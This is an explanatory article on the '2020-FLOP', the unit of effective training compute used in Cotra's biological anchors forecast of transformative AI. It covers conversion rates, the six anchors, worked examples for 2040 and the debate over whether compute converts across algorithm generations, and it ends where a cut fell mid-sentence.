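# The 2020-FLOP: measuring AI training compute in units of 2020 algorithms

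## What a 2020-FLOP measures

A 2020-FLOP is a unit of computing work for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is one arithmetic operation, valued at what it could achieve with the training methods of 2020. Ajeya Cotra used the unit in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

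According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, she asked in which year an AI project might be able to get enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single system whose many running copies would together have the transformative effect. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. Answering it requires an estimate of how much computation the training would take and a projection of how much a project could afford each year up to 2100.

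Algorithms, the methods developers use to design and train a model, improve over time, so the same result takes less computation. A training run of 10^27 operations in 2040 should therefore achieve more than a run of the same size in 2020, but a count of operations alone doesn't show the difference. Epoch AI points out that algorithms, unlike compute, have no standard unit. The 2020-FLOP therefore measures improvements in algorithms by the computation they save.

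FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The number of operations a machine performs each second is its speed, measured in FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, an amount some authors use as a unit and call a petaflop/s-day. Counts of FLOP can differ by a factor of two, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes, because hardware often does a multiplication and an addition in one step, and some measuring tools record the pair as one operation where most people count two. That difference matters little here, since Cotra's estimates range over more than ten orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

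The 2020-FLOP measures the compute needed to train a model, not to run it. Training sets the model's parameters, the numerical values inside it, by working through very large amounts of data or simulated experience. Running the model means using it after those values are set. Cotra's central estimate for running a transformative model is about 10^16 FLOP per second of work at human pace, and training it would take many orders of magnitude more. Training compute usually means the compute of the final training run, a convention that *Compute and AI Alignment* also follows, so the figure excludes failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

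### The 2020 requirement

Cotra uses this unit to measure the 2020 requirement, which is the smallest amount of training compute with which the experts of 2020 could have trained a transformative model, given roughly two to five years to experiment and design the training run. The two to five years come from her definition of technical difficulty. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which extends Cotra's model, specifies that the experts spend those years experimenting with the new quantity of compute. Davidson's target is somewhat different from TAI, namely AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, but the counterfactual is the same.

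The definition is counterfactual, since it concerns what people in 2020 could have made with compute on a scale that nobody then had. For example, 10^30 FLOP would have cost ten trillion dollars at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra calls optimistic even for a well-optimised run in 2020.

The two to five years also determine what "2020 algorithms" covers. The term includes the network architectures of the time, the standard training method of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and whatever researchers could have worked out from there in a few years. When Cotra considers whether a model might learn from far less data than existing trends suggest, she asks whether researchers could achieve this with about two to five years of effort. If they could, the 2020 requirement would reflect the saving. Any training run that works counts, even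 if it differs from the designs she sketches, and she assumes the necessary data and training environments are available.

The unit excludes anything that needed a longer period of discovery. One of Cotra's examples is a network that researchers could specify with about as much information as the human genome holds. She doubts that researchers in 2020 could have designed one quickly, because they would have had to understand how the genome codes for the brain or match that coding without understanding it. Another example is a set of tactics for teaching a model long-range skills through frequent feedback on short tasks. These tactics require infrastructure and know-how, and she finds it more plausible that they would make a large difference in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The unit also excludes cheaper chips, which lower the cost of a training run without changing the number of operations it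 needs.

The boundary between 2020 algorithms and later improvements is not sharp. Experts in 2020, given two years and an enormous computer, might well have found a training trick that a laboratory published in 2022. If so, the trick is part of the 2020 requirement and not an improvement on it. "2020 algorithms" is best read as the knowledge available in 2020 plus a short period of work.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) illustrates the counterfactual with a story in which a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind, which really spent about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, instead spends 10^35 on something else, and every other laboratory scales up likewise. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that TAI appears by the end of 2020 in this story, as a concrete way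 of asking how likely it is that the 2020 requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less. His own answer was 90%, against about 50% by his reading of Cotra's graph. The story differs slightly from the definition, since the fairy's researchers have their years of experiment before the end of 2020 and Cotra's have them afterwards. But it shows why the definition includes those years. People who have only worked with small computers would need time to learn how to use a vast one, and without that time the requirement would partly reflect their inexperience.

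Since nobody can run the experiment, Cotra states the 2020 requirement as a probability distribution over amounts of compute. The distribution puts almost no weight below 10^23 FLOP, because AlphaStar had already used that much and was not transformative. This floor applies only to 2020 algorithms, and Cotra notes that the requirement could drop below it in later years.

### Two ways of keeping the accounts

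To use the 2020 requirement in a later year one needs a conversion rate, the number of 2020-FLOP that one FLOP of the later year is worth. One also needs the physical compute of a training run, which is simply the number of operations it performs, with no adjustment for the quality of its algorithms. Write R for the 2020 requirement, k for the conversion rate in year Y, and C for the physical compute of the largest run that a project can afford in that year. Enough compute for TAI is affordable when

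C ≥ R / k

On this way of reckoning, progress in algorithms lowers the requirement. Multiplying both sides by k gives

k × C ≥ R

and now the requirement stays put while progress raises the value of the compute. Cotra keeps her accounts in the first form. Davidson mostly uses the second, and describes the two as equivalent.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that one FLOP in year Y is worth 100 FLOP in 2020, and that a project in year Y can afford 10^27 FLOP. We can divide the requirement by 100, which gives 10^28 FLOP, or multiply the project's compute by 100, which gives 10^29 2020-FLOP. Either way, the project can afford a tenth of the compute it needs.

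The same holds when the requirement is a distribution. Dividing the requirement by 100 shifts the whole curve down two orders of magnitude, and the chance that the project has enough compute to train TAI is the share of the shifted curve at or below 10^27. This equals the share of the original curve at or below 10^29.

The equivalence holds only if k is the same on both sides. Cotra derives the 2020 requirement from six alternative hypotheses, her "biological anchors", and sets a separate limit for each on how far algorithms can improve, so k may differ between hypotheses in later decades. Lowering the requirement handles this easily, but raising the value of compute would take up to six values for the same training run, one per hypothesis.

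### Effective compute, physical compute and price

The product k × C has a name of its own, effective compute. Davidson defines it by a short formula:

effective compute = software × physical compute

"Software" here means the quality of the algorithms for training AI, relative to those of a base year. If the base year is 2020, software is the number of 2020-FLOP that one physical FLOP is worth. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software is worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, makes the same distinction between "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP".

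The 2020-FLOP is the unit of effective compute when the base year is 2020. A requirement of 10^36 2020-FLOP means that a training run must achieve what 10^36 FLOP would have achieved with 2020 algorithms. At Davidson's ten-to-one ratio, a developer with 2025 software could meet this requirement with 10^35 physical FLOP. For a run that uses 2020 algorithms, physical and effective compute are equal.

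FLOP per dollar is something else again. It measures how much computation a dollar buys, which depends on chips and their prices and has nothing to do with how well a training method uses the computation. Davidson's longer formula keeps the parts separate:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The project in the example might have reached its 10^27 FLOP by spending a billion dollars at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Better algorithms multiply this by 100, giving 10^29 2020-FLOP. If the price of computation halves, the same budget buys twice as many FLOP. If the algorithms become twice as good, the budget buys the same number of FLOP, but each is equivalent to twice as many 2020-FLOP. Either change doubles effective compute, as would doubling the budget, and in the model all three bring TAI closer by the same amount. Cheaper chips also reduce the cost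 of training a given model, so a forecaster who attributed that whole reduction to algorithms and then added the fall in chip prices would count the cheaper chips twice.

In this formula, Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute. He also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of 2020. In his framework, the most advanced AI comes from improving and scaling up existing approaches, without a new paradigm.

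### The choice of 2020

The arithmetic works with any base year. Cotra wrote in 2020, so those were the algorithms she could judge. If Davidson's ten-to-one ratio is exact, moving the base year to 2025 lowers the requirement from 10^30 to 10^29 and the conversion rate for year Y from 100 to 10, so the project is as far from its goal as before.

| Unit of account | Requirement | Project's compute | Share of requirement met |
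|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP of year Y | 10^28 | 10^27 | one tenth |
| 2020-FLOP | 10^30 | 10^29 | one tenth |
| 2025-FLOP | 10^29 | 10^28 | one tenth |

If a forecaster converts the old requirement to a new base year, the figures change but the forecast doesn't, much as restating a budget in another year's prices doesn't change what it can buy. Estimating the requirement again in light of later algorithms and evidence produces a new forecast.

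Other forecasters have chosen other base years. In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one participant centres a distribution for TAI on about 10^32 FLOP "using 2023 algorithms", with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. That figure is not directly comparable with Cotra's, which are in 2020-FLOP. If one FLOP with 2023 algorithms achieved as much as four with 2020 algorithms, the centre would be 4 × 10^32 2020-FLOP. A factor of four is small compared with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, but the correction grows with the distance between base years, and a compute requirement without a base year is hard to interpret.

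Cotra's report uses the terms "2020 training computation requirements" and "2020 compute requirements", and gives the amounts in plain FLOP, with the year only in the heading. Commenters debating the report on internet forums put the year in the unit and wrote "2020-FLOPS-equivalent". The capital S is misleading, because FLOPS commonly means operations per second and the commenters meant a total. "2020-FLOP" drops the S and refers to the same total.

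## How the unit works in the biological anchors model

Cotra bases each of her six anchors on a biological quantity, such as the computation a human brain performs in its first few decades. For each anchor, she also forecasts how far algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed. Each forecast uses a halving time, which is how long the compute needed takes to halve, and a ceiling, which is the largest total reduction possible by 2100.

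### The six anchors

- Lifetime: training takes about a thousand times the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- Short horizon: training produces a neural network that runs on somewhat more computation than the brain, and this network can learn what it needs from feedback on seconds or minutes of experience.
- Medium horizon: the same network needs feedback on hours or days of experience.
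- Long horizon: the same network needs feedback on experience that lasts from weeks to decades.
- Genome: the network runs on as much computation as in the three horizon anchors, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and learns from experience that lasts years.
- Evolution: training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.

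| Anchor | Weight | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10^34 |
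| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10^36 |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true compute requirement falls where that anchor puts it. The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% is her probability that TAI would need more compute than any of the anchors implies. She set the weights partly by starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight because she found it plausible that researchers could shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, and less plausible that they could shorten it by five or six.

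The lifetime anchor has the smallest weight. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Even after Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, the anchor implied a good chance that an affordable training run would already have been enough. She therefore reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, in addition to setting the floor at 10^23. Together, these changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. They removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% from each of the others.

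Summaries of the report differ on these figures. Epoch AI reverses Cotra's weights for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, giving them 15% and 20% respectively, with medians of about 10^32 and 10^37. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45. Part 3 of the report, where Cotra explains each weight, is the better source.

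### The training formula

The lifetime and evolution anchors start from a total amount of computation. For the other four, Cotra has to build the total up from the size of the model and the amount of experience it needs:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person would in one second. For a model that reads text, a subjective second covers three or four words. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with P. Cotra's central values are 1,700 for K (a constant unrelated to the conversion rate k) and 0.8 for α.

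H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Next-word prediction gives immediate feedback on each word, so its horizon can be about a second. If a model writes novels and gets feedback only on the finished book, the horizon may be years.

One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She supposes that the model has 3 × 10^9 parameters and performs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and that each data point is an hour (3,600 seconds) of play. The formula then gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost $200 million, and she was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such a model.

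Cotra's central values for a transformative model are 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the medium-horizon anchor has a typical horizon of about nine hours. Together these give about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, while her stated median is 3 × 10^34. She obtained the median by combining whole probability distributions, so it needn't equal the product of the central values, but the two are within an order of magnitude.

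Horizon length is her largest source of uncertainty, and it is why one kind of network accounts for three anchors. The short range is 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium range is 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days), and the long range is 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years). She takes the long range seriously because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That ability evolved over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might need feedback on a similar timescale.

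Required compute is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more compute, and the three medians should be about a thousandfold apart. Cotra's are about 3,000-fold apart and Epoch AI's about 300-fold, which suggests that the published figures are accurate to about half an order of magnitude.

In the short-horizon figures, the stated ceiling is 2 OOM, but the median falls only 1.5 OOM, from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29. A 2020 median of 3 × 10^31 would fit both the ceiling and the thousandfold gap to the medium-horizon anchor, so 10^31 is probably a rounded figure or a mistake.

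### From halving times to conversion rates

A halving time and a ceiling are enough to give a conversion rate for any year. If the halving time is h years, the ceiling is c orders of magnitude, and t years have passed since 2020, then

k = 2^(t/h), up to a maximum of 10^c

For the medium-horizon anchor, k is 32 in 2030, after five halvings, and it stops growing at 1,000. For simplicity, this rule assumes that the halvings start in 2020 and continue at a steady rate until k reaches that ceiling. In Cotra's model, progress slows as it approaches the ceiling.

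Cotra took the halving times from published measurements of algorithmic progress and lengthened them by judgement. She set them separately for each anchor, and Hadshar, who later reran the model with numbers from a forecasting tournament, quotes her reason. If TAI needs little compute even with 2020 algorithms, there should be less waste left to remove, so further savings should be harder to find. The evolution anchor, by contrast, allows for a training process hardly more efficient than a rerun of natural selection. Cotra thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, so such a process would leave later researchers more to improve.

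At a steady rate of algorithmic progress, the short- and medium-horizon anchors reach their ceilings in 2040, the lifetime anchor in 2043, the long-horizon anchor in 2047, the genome anchor in 2050 and the evolution anchor in 2053. After 2053 no conversion rate rises, and only cheaper chips and larger budgets make an anchor's requirement easier to meet. Shorter halving times would bring these dates forward without raising the ceilings, so the ceilings matter more than the halving times in the second half of the century.

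The conversion rate applies to the whole compute requirement, regardless of which term in the formula improves. The model treats a smaller network that does the same work, or a method that needs fewer data points, as a reduction in compute. Shorter horizons are harder to fit into the model. If researchers learned to train long-range skills through frequent feedback, a task might move from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. That would reduce the compute required by about three orders of magnitude, as much as the medium-horizon anchor's ceiling allows in total. Cotra writes that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but hers keeps the anchors' relative weights fixed.

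### Breakthroughs

Halving times describe steady improvement. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra distinguishes this from a breakthrough, which would take the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" to "broadly feasible". She accounts for breakthroughs through the probability that the requirement exceeds every anchor, rather than in 2020-FLOP. Her best guess for that probability is 10% in 2025, falling to 3% by 2100.

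Cotra assumes that nobody will develop TAI this century as long as the requirement exceeds every anchor. A breakthrough moves probability from this category to the anchors in proportion to their weights. By 2100, the anchors have gained a total of seven percentage points, and the medium-horizon anchor has risen from 30% to about 32%.

A conversion rate couldn't describe such a change, because it would have to start from a known requirement, and Cotra doesn't give one. Her graph of the 2020 requirement represents this case with a hump to the right of the evolution anchor, but she chose the hump's position arbitrarily, and it doesn't affect the dates.

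The 10% is a judgement. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50% or more, partly because AI had already made progress on abilities such as recognising objects with far less computation than evolution used. She estimated that the whole AlphaStar training run was equivalent to less than one second of evolutionary history.

### A worked example for 2040

Cotra projects the physical compute of the largest affordable run from 2025, when she expects a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest training run to cost $1 billion. The amount of computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so by 2040 it has doubled six times and reached 2.56 × 10^19. Spending doubles every two years, which makes seven and a half doublings and a budget of about $181 billion. Multiplying the two gives

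2.56 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar × $1.81 × 10^11 ≈ 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP

The medium-horizon anchor starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Halving every two years from 2020 to 2040 would reduce this by a factor of 1,024, but the reduction is capped at 1,000. The requirement in 2040 is therefore 3 × 10^31 physical FLOP, and the project's compute is about 6.5 times too small.

We can also leave the requirement at 3 × 10^34 2020-FLOP and convert the project's compute instead. Under this anchor, each FLOP in 2040 is worth 1,000 2020-FLOP, so the project has 4.6 × 10^33 2020-FLOP, which is again about 6.5 times too small.

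The result depends heavily on the simplifications. Hadshar quotes Cotra's estimate that a project in 2040 would spend about $100 billion, which she rounded to a doubling time of two years. With exactly $100 billion, the shortfall is about 12-fold. If the halvings began in 2025, as the projections of prices and spending do, only seven and a half would occur by 2040, and the shortfall with the original budget would be about 36-fold.

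TAI would still be possible in 2040 despite a shortfall, even if the medium-horizon anchor is right. The requirement of 3 × 10^31 is a median, so a project with that much compute would have an even chance of having enough. The distribution around it covers many orders of magnitude, so a project with 6.5 times less compute would have a chance only somewhat below one half. If prices and spending continued on the same trends, the project would reach the median about three years later without further algorithmic progress.

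### A conversion rate for each anchor

Under the short-horizon anchor, the halving time is three years, so the compute requirement falls by the maximum of 2 OOM over 20 years, and one FLOP in 2040 is worth about 100 2020-FLOP. The project's 4.6 × 10^30 physical FLOP are then worth 4.6 × 10^32 2020-FLOP, a tenth of what they were worth under the medium-horizon anchor. The short-horizon anchor requires only 10^31 2020-FLOP, so the project has 46 times as much as it needs. With the higher median of 3 × 10^31, it would still have about 15 times as much.

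Doing the same for all six anchors gives:

| Anchor | 2020-FLOP per FLOP of 2040 | Budget in 2020-FLOP | Median 2020 requirement | Budget divided by requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 53 | 2.4 × 10^32 | 10^28 | 24,000 |
| Short horizon | 100 | 4.6 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 46 |
| Genome | 102 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^33 | 0.16 |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 | 4.6 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 0.15 |
| Long horizon | 1,024 | 4.7 × 10^33 | 10^38 | 0.00005 |
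| Evolution | 1,024 | 4.7 × 10^33 | 10^41 | 0.00000005 |

The model therefore has no single conversion rate for 2040. One physical FLOP is worth about 20 times as many 2020-FLOP under the evolution anchor as under the lifetime anchor. By 2100, when every anchor has reached its ceiling, the rates range from 100 to 100,000. They differ because the rate measures how much compute later algorithms save on the way to TAI, and Cotra expects a larger saving if TAI requires more compute with 2020 algorithms. In her model, a statement like "one FLOP of 2040 is worth 1,000 2020-FLOP" is incomplete unless it specifies the anchor.

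The different rates also change how far apart the anchors are. In 2020 the medium-horizon median is ten times the genome median, but by 2040 both are about 3 × 10^31 physical FLOP, because algorithms have improved ten times as much under the medium-horizon anchor.

To get from here to a forecast, the model repeats the comparison with the whole distribution for each anchor:

chance that enough compute is affordable = sum over the anchors of w × S(k × C)

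Here w is the anchor's weight in that year, C is the physical compute of the largest affordable run, k is the anchor's own conversion rate, and S is the share of the anchor's 2020 distribution at or below the resulting number of 2020-FLOP. Epoch AI reports that with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the sum is about 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100.

Merging the six distributions into one and moving it down by an average rate each year would give different probabilities. Using the medium-horizon rate for every anchor in 2040 would give the project about ten times too much credit under the short-horizon and genome anchors and about 19 times too much under the lifetime anchor. A single rate would also keep the gaps between anchors constant, whereas in Cotra's model the medians span 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 and only 10 by 2100.

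## Whether compute can be converted between algorithms of different years

The calculation for 2040 took it for granted that a FLOP of one year has a definite worth in FLOP of another. This is true only if four premises hold:

1. Some finite amount of compute would have been enough to train TAI with 2020 algorithms.
2. Better algorithms act like a multiplier on compute, so a later method achieves what the older one would have achieved with k times as much.
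3. The multiplier is much the same for small and large training runs, and for different tasks.
4. Training compute is the quantity that decides what a model can do.

### A finite requirement

Much of the argument about the unit took place in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which rejects Cotra's whole method. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is close enough to TAI for this purpose.) The commenter Mark Xu stated the requirement in "2020-FLOPS-equivalent" and assumed a conversion rate that grows predictably over time. He accepted that any one algorithm has diminishing returns, but expected the next one to be better by a predictable ratio.

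Vanessa Kosoy asked what it could mean to convert compute between algorithms of different years. If 2020 algorithms stop improving with scale, they can't match a later algorithm without "some truly astronomical amount" of compute, and the conversion rate has no useful value. To get around this, she considered extending the old curve of performance against compute past the point where the algorithm stops improving. That would require a reason to think the curve keeps its shape when methods change, and a scale of performance on which to place TAI. Chess has Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, and Kosoy asked whether anyone had a "real life elo" for comparing AI systems with people.

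Daniel Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and asked what the obstacles were supposed to be. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how large it was. Kokotajlo then referred her to Cotra's definition. He also conceded that a neural network the size of a brain, which Kosoy had particularly criticized, deserved less weight than it gets in Cotra's anchors.

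The definition does answer part of Kosoy's question. Any training run that works counts, so the requirement is still meaningful if one algorithm stalls. If every available method stalls, however, the requirement is infinite. A formal version of the conversion has the same gap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function f such that the newer algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the older one with compute C. They note that f may have no value where an algorithm has reached a plateau.

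Kokotajlo's case for 10^35 comes from the Compute Fairy thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which sketches several projects that researchers could have tried with that much compute. OmegaStar is an enormously enlarged AlphaStar that learns many games instead of one. Skunkworks searches for engineering designs by simulating huge numbers of them. If any one of the projects would have had a transformative effect, the 2020 requirement is at most 10^35 FLOP, so a sceptic needs a reason to doubt them all. The experiment supports this upper limit only as far as one trusts judgements about projects that nobody has tried. It can't provide a conversion rate, because it gives no estimate of how much compute the algorithms of 2030 would need.

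Yudkowsky suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level if developers scaled it up to the size of a brain. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he didn't expect the exact design to work either, but that something not too far from it was a strong contender. Language models have since become much more capable than GPT-3, but developers have changed much more than their size, so this doesn't settle what a 2020 design would have done at 10^35 FLOP.

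Rerunning evolution is also a fallback that hardly depends on the state of knowledge. Yudkowsky suggests that in 1960 the way to get AGI from an unlimited computer with the fewest operations might have been a vast tournament among evolving programs, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By the same rough estimate, gradient descent had reduced the requirement by ten orders of magnitude by the time he wrote. Over sixty years that is a halving about every 1.8 years, close to Cotra's fastest rate. But the reduction came from replacing one method with another, and nobody in 1960 could have predicted it from a trend. It is therefore fairly easy to believe that a finite amount of compute would be enough with any year's algorithms, but much harder to believe that the conversion rate between years is predictable.

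### Old methods with more compute

Yudkowsky tested the idea of a steady multiplier against the past. If the compute for a fixed result halves every two or three years, he argued, old methods should match new ones with a modest amount of extra compute. He drew three consequences:

- A language model without the Transformer, the network design of 2017 on which GPT models rest, or any other technique invented after 2017, should match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's compute.
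- The technology of 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.
- Techniques from before deep learning should reproduce any result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

Yudkowsky estimates that Cotra's model implies a 50-fold gain since 2006. This is about right, since halving the compute needed every 2.5 to 3 years gives a factor between 32 and 64 over fifteen years.

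Yudkowsky found these consequences unbelievable. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and had no standard way to get better results from much more compute. The team that won the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky says they didn't train one larger model instead because larger models of the time didn't help much, so fifty times the compute would have been of little use to them.

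The essay is a dialogue with an imagined Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky leaves its defence on this point blank. Cotra replied in the comments that, given the few years her definition allows for experiment, she thought good researchers could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more. Kokotajlo guessed that she meant her halving time as an average, with much faster progress on some tasks.

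There are now measurements for the GPT-2 example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 compute levels, a Transformer needed about 77 times less compute than an LSTM, the usual network for language before it. They cite two other estimates, of 60 times and 20 to 50 times. Yudkowsky was right that a factor of two is far too small, but the older design still needed only tens of times more compute, a gap that could in principle be closed. His 2006 example is harder to answer, because researchers then may have had no way to use the extra compute.

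Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range of compute in which more compute improves it, and that the returns fall steeply beyond that range. On this view, an older and a newer algorithm perform similarly within the older one's range, and the newer one's main advantage is that it keeps improving with compute beyond that range. A multiplier can then describe progress in the best methods over time, even if it fails for a particular pair of algorithms. Kosoy doubted that this progress would be smooth when the methods differ so much.

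Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky addresses the broader complaint that the makers of AGI will use compute in some way Cotra didn't foresee, but not the backward test. He wrote that the argument doesn't depend on foreseeing it. Once a project can afford to train TAI by a known but wasteful method, somebody will plausibly have done it by that method or a cheaper one. A new paradigm would then only bring the date forward, which makes the estimate a soft upper bound. He also thought it rash to be confident that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040, given that deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

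The reply works for a bound, because a bound still holds if the conversion rate is too low. But Cotra decided to treat her figures as a rough central estimate, because she judged that other simplifications bias them in the opposite direction. For a central estimate, an error in the conversion rate matters whether the rate is too high or too low.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, illustrates the worry about paradigms with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist observes that the moon already does, and concludes that ships will too once shipbuilders can make them as big as the moon. Ships were getting bigger, but size was the wrong thing to measure. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that compute had so far been the right thing to measure. Improvements since 2020 had worked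 as a multiple on compute, and the shift he understood Yudkowsky to predict, comparable to the invention of the aeroplane, hadn't come. This is good evidence for the multiplier within deep learning, but it doesn't show whether the multiplier would survive a change as large as the one from 2006 to 2021.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even when a multiplier exists, it may depend on the level of performance at which it is measured. A commenter under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, but practically no amount of compute would bring the algorithms of 1995 to the level of 2015, because they don't scale that far.

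Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss (a measure of prediction error). All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so a forecaster who multiplies published improvements will probably overstate their joint effect. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better division of text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network at a time) raised the total to only about 76.

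They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and plotted loss against compute. The Transformers improved faster as compute grew. They needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. When extended to about 10^22 FLOP, the curves and the other estimates imply a total gain of 3,360 times. That was the trend level for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used far more. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale, the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data.

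The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from very small models across several orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The basic pattern needs less extrapolation, since the gap already widens within the experiments.

A small calculation shows what different slopes do to a conversion rate. Let E be the loss above the lowest level that any model could reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that E falls as compute to the power 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, and their fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP. Scaling E to equal 1 at the crossing gives

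old algorithm: E = (C / 10^13)^−0.067

new algorithm: E = (C / 10^13)^−0.093

A new run of size C matches the old run that has the same E. Solving for the size of the old run and dividing by C gives the conversion rate:

k = (C / 10^13)^0.39

| New run (FLOP) | Conversion rate | Equivalent old run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| 10^19 | 210 | 2.1 × 10^21 |
| 10^22 | 3,100 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

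The rate grows about 15-fold with every thousandfold increase in compute, even though the algorithms are the same in every row. If the curves were parallel, all three numbers in the middle column would be the same.

Suppose a result requires 10^30 FLOP with the old algorithm. A forecaster who measured a conversion rate of 210 at 10^19 FLOP would expect the new algorithm to need about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. It would actually need only 1.8 × 10^25, because the rate at that size is about 57,000, so the forecast is too high by a factor of about 270. When the rate depends on scale, the correct rate is the one at the size of the run that meets the requirement, and for TAI that size is far beyond any experiment.

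How much this affects the 2020-FLOP depends on what changed after 2020. The Transformer is already part of 2020 algorithms, so its advantage over the LSTM doesn't enter the conversion rate. Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly parallel curves for a modern Transformer and one with four components from its early years, which suggests a constant multiplier describes many later refinements fairly well.

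The division of compute between model size and data is a more awkward case. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow equally fast. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 advice takes about 3 times as much compute as following the 2022 advice at 10^22 FLOP, and about 11,000 times as much at 10^30 FLOP. The
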